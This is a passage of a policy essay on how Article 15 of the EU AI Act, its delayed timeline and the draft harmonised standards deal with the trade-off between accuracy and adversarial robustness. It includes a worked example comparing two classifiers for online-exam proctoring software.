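artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists the same dates with the original wording of the article, so the Omnibus changed when providers must comply but not what Article 15 requires of them. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, makes a similar point about the whole reform. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For adversarial examples, the bigger problem is that nobody can tell how much it demands.

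Some products will fall under their own sector's law instead. According to a commentary on the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery will no longer fall under the full high-risk rules of the AI Act. The Commission must write those requirements, including Article 15's, into the machinery regulation. A manufacturer of industrial robots will therefore probably face the same undefined "appropriate level" under a different law. Article 15 already did not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to vehicle-approval law. This limits Article 15's effect on misread road signs, one of the most common examples in robustness research.

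### Standards in progress

The detail should come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system complies unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which it has requested standards, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate areas.

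The responsible standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Omnibus lists this delay as one reason for postponing the rules. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers how a provider organises and checks its work (quality management), so it is unlikely to help much in choosing between accuracy and robustness.

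Work on standards for accuracy and robustness has restarted as two separate projects. In May 2025 the plan was for a single standard on both, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. In August 2026 DIN listed a new project for each. A joint standard would have been the natural place to explain how to weigh accuracy against robustness. Two standards could each describe their own measurements and leave the provider to resolve the conflict. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 list from Portail Qualité, also includes a planned standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems.

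The cybersecurity standard, the one that covers adversarial examples, is further along. CEN members began reviewing the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The draft has sections on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests, deciding how much the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't give a size for "small".

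The draft probably does not set minimum scores for particular kinds of classifier. According to its table of contents, adversarial testing takes up less than two pages and acceptance criteria less than one, which is too little space to set perturbation budgets and scores for every high-risk use. The draft also lets providers replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, if they justify this in the technical documentation.

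Objections to the draft may not change the first published version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a standard can skip its final vote if the review is positive, and the drafters then deal with comments in the next version. Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed.

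### The Tübingen critique

While the Act was still a draft, Gabriele Carovano and Alexander Meinke of the University of Tübingen argued that it ignored unavoidable conflicts between fairness, cybersecurity and accuracy. In *Improving Fairness and Cybersecurity in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, they warned that developers could choose the definition of fairness, or the type of attack to address, that interfered least with their profits. They also objected to leaving these choices to standards bodies, which lack democratic representation and which companies might capture.

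In one study, researchers trained models to score job applicants from photographs of their faces. They plotted each model's error against its vulnerability to adversarial examples and drew the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They propose that the law forbid the sale of any model off the frontier, because a better one exists. Under their proposal, a public institute could also set binding thresholds for particular uses, with the European Parliament's approval. Where the institute set no threshold, developers would have to choose a reasonable balance between accuracy and robustness and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

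The final Act adopts only the weaker parts of this.

| Proposal by Carovano and Meinke | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Binding metrics and thresholds for particular uses | None in the Act; the Commission encourages benchmarks |
| Sell only models on the Pareto frontier | No such duty |
| Choose a reasonable balance | Article 9 asks for an "appropriate balance" when providers implement the high-risk requirements |
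| Explain the chosen model and the rejected ones | Annex IV requires providers to document decisions about trade-offs, but does not ask about each rejected model |

The Act recognises that its requirements can conflict but doesn't resolve those conflicts. The 2021 draft already included the duty to document trade-offs, so the claim that it left trade-offs out is somewhat too strong. But the critique is right that a provider has no figure to aim for and an authority has none to enforce.

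A strict duty to stay on the Pareto frontier would be difficult to apply because the frontier moves quickly. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and by 2025 a vision transformer had beaten it on both clean and robust accuracy. A provider using the older model would have had to withdraw it or argue that the duty applied only on the day of sale.

A model's place on the frontier also depends on the attack used to test it. The MeanSparse version of the leading CIFAR-10 model could have been on the frontier until a stronger attack showed that the original was better in both clean accuracy and robustness. An undefended model with no robustness can be on the frontier if it has the highest clean accuracy, so the duty would not guarantee any robustness without a threshold or the balance requirement.

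### Later legal and technical analyses

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, similarly find that the final text of Article 15 sets general aims without parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. They argue that no single definition of robustness can fill this gap, because a provider must first specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes. For example, adversarial attacks matter for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus.

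They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, and more specific standards for each field. They also propose a shared collection of tests and benchmarks to which providers could add new methods. This would suit adversarial robustness well, since a test can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a stronger attack.

Two other papers propose practical checks based on Article 15. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the article with stress tests, checks for changes in the incoming data, red teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and checks on whether a model's confidence is justified. A per-pixel attack would be only one item on such a list. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives providers a list of questions, such as whether the organisation using the system can understand the accuracy documentation.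 Both help a provider organise evidence, but neither gives a rule for choosing between a more accurate model and a more robust one.

### Guidance from NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the conflict more directly. In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, it warns that making a system more robust can lower its accuracy, and expects organisations to decide which property to prioritise for each use. It also recommends testing each defence with strong attacks adapted to it. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum score.

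The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, which Europe adopted as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (*prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* in its European draft) explains how to select and use formal methods, which prove that a network has a given property. A draft of Part 3 from ISO/IEC (2026) covers statistical methods. The stated scopes of Parts 1 and 2 do not include how to weigh robustness against accuracy.

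The choice of method can still affect the trade-off. A provider who wants a formal proof of robustness for most images would have to use a network trained to make such proofs possible, and this training currently reduces clean accuracy far more than ordinary adversarial training does.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. One way to apply this definition would be to limit how far accuracy may fall under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy falls by about 20 points for the leading robust model but only about 12 for RobustBench's small certified network, which is much less accurate to begin with. A rule allowing a 15-point drop would accept the small network and reject the leader, although the leader correctly classifies more than twice as many attacked pictures. A legal test should therefore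 use robust accuracy rather than the size of the drop.

### Choosing between two classifiers

Suppose a company sells software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags pictures that show a phone. The Act treats systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students as high-risk under Annex III, so Article 15 will apply from December 2027. A student could run a program that alters the webcam picture before the software receives it. The per-pixel budget is therefore a more realistic test here than for a car's camera, although the student need not stay within it.

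The company has two classifiers. Classifier A has 99% clean accuracy and no robustness. Classifier B has 94% clean accuracy and 72% robust accuracy at 8/255. The table shows how many mistakes each would make in 100,000 pictures.

| Share of pictures altered | Mistakes by A | Mistakes by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 1,990 | 6,220 |
| 5% | 5,950 | 7,100 |
| 10% | 10,900 | 8,200 |

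If all mistakes do equal harm, B is better once students alter more than about 6.5% of the pictures. But most mistakes under attack would be missed phones, while some ordinary mistakes would be false accusations. If a missed phone did a tenth as much harm as the average ordinary mistake, the break-even share would rise to about 41%.

Article 15 doesn't tell the company which classifier to choose. Either choice could be defensible, depending on the evidence in four sets of documents:

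- **The risk management file** should estimate who could alter pictures, how often they would do it and how much harm each kind of mistake would cause. It should also explain how the company balanced accuracy against resistance to attack.
- **The technical documentation** should record the trade-off and the test results. For B, these should include the budget, the attacks, the number of test pictures and the results for each class.
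- **The instructions for use** should give both clean and robust accuracy, with their limits. A university may not understand "72% at 8/255". It would be clearer to write that a student with the right software could make the system misclassify at least 28 of every 100 pictures, counting those it gets wrong anyway.
- **The monitoring plan** should explain how the company will look for attacks after the sale, because the choice depends on an estimate that could turn out to be wrong.

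To justify A, the company would need other protections, since paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks. It could block programs that imitate a webcam, and it could have people check a random sample of recordings. Paragraph 5 mentions detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them, so the company could argue that these measures are enough. To justify B, it would have to explain why 5,000 extra mistakes in every 100,000 unaltered pictures are acceptable, especially if many are false accusations.

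### Would a fixed threshold help?

Now suppose the law required at least 70% robust accuracy at 8/255. The company could sell B but not A, whatever evidence it had about attacks. The rule would prevent 2,700 mistakes per 100,000 pictures if students altered 10% of them, but it would cause 4,230 additional mistakes if they altered only 1%.

The best argument for a robustness threshold is that providers don't bear all the harm from attacks. A buyer can notice poor clean accuracy in everyday use, but may not discover weak robustness until somebody exploits it. Providers competing for customers therefore have a reason to prefer the more accurate model and describe its robustness as "appropriate". A threshold would hold them all to the same minimum, which authorities could check, and even a low one would rule out most undefended models.

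A single threshold for all high-risk image classifiers would be a mistake. The leading CIFAR-10 model would pass a threshold of 70% robust accuracy, but the leading CIFAR-100 model reaches only 42.66% at the same perturbation budget. A threshold low enough for difficult tasks would be easy to meet on simpler ones. A single threshold could also force a provider to accept thousands of extra mistakes to stop an attack that nobody has a reason to use, without protecting against stickers or changes in lighting. And an average score could hide a dangerous weakness in one class.

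Providers could also pass with a defence that only looks robust. The k-winners-take-all defence would have passed a 50% threshold on its originally reported score, before stronger attacks broke it. A rule would need to require testing with attacks adapted to the defence and specify what happens when a later attack lowers a model's score below the threshold. Withdrawing the model immediately could be disruptive, but leaving it on sale would keep a known weakness in use.

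These objections are much weaker against thresholds for particular uses, which Carovano and Meinke proposed. For exam software, a regulator could choose a budget that matches what students can do, set separate limits for false accusations and missed phones, and update the attacks regularly. It would still need evidence that students alter enough pictures to justify the extra mistakes. Until it has that evidence, it could set no pass mark but require every provider to run the same attacks and publish both accuracies. Buyers could then compare A with B, and a provider with a good reason to sell A could still do so.
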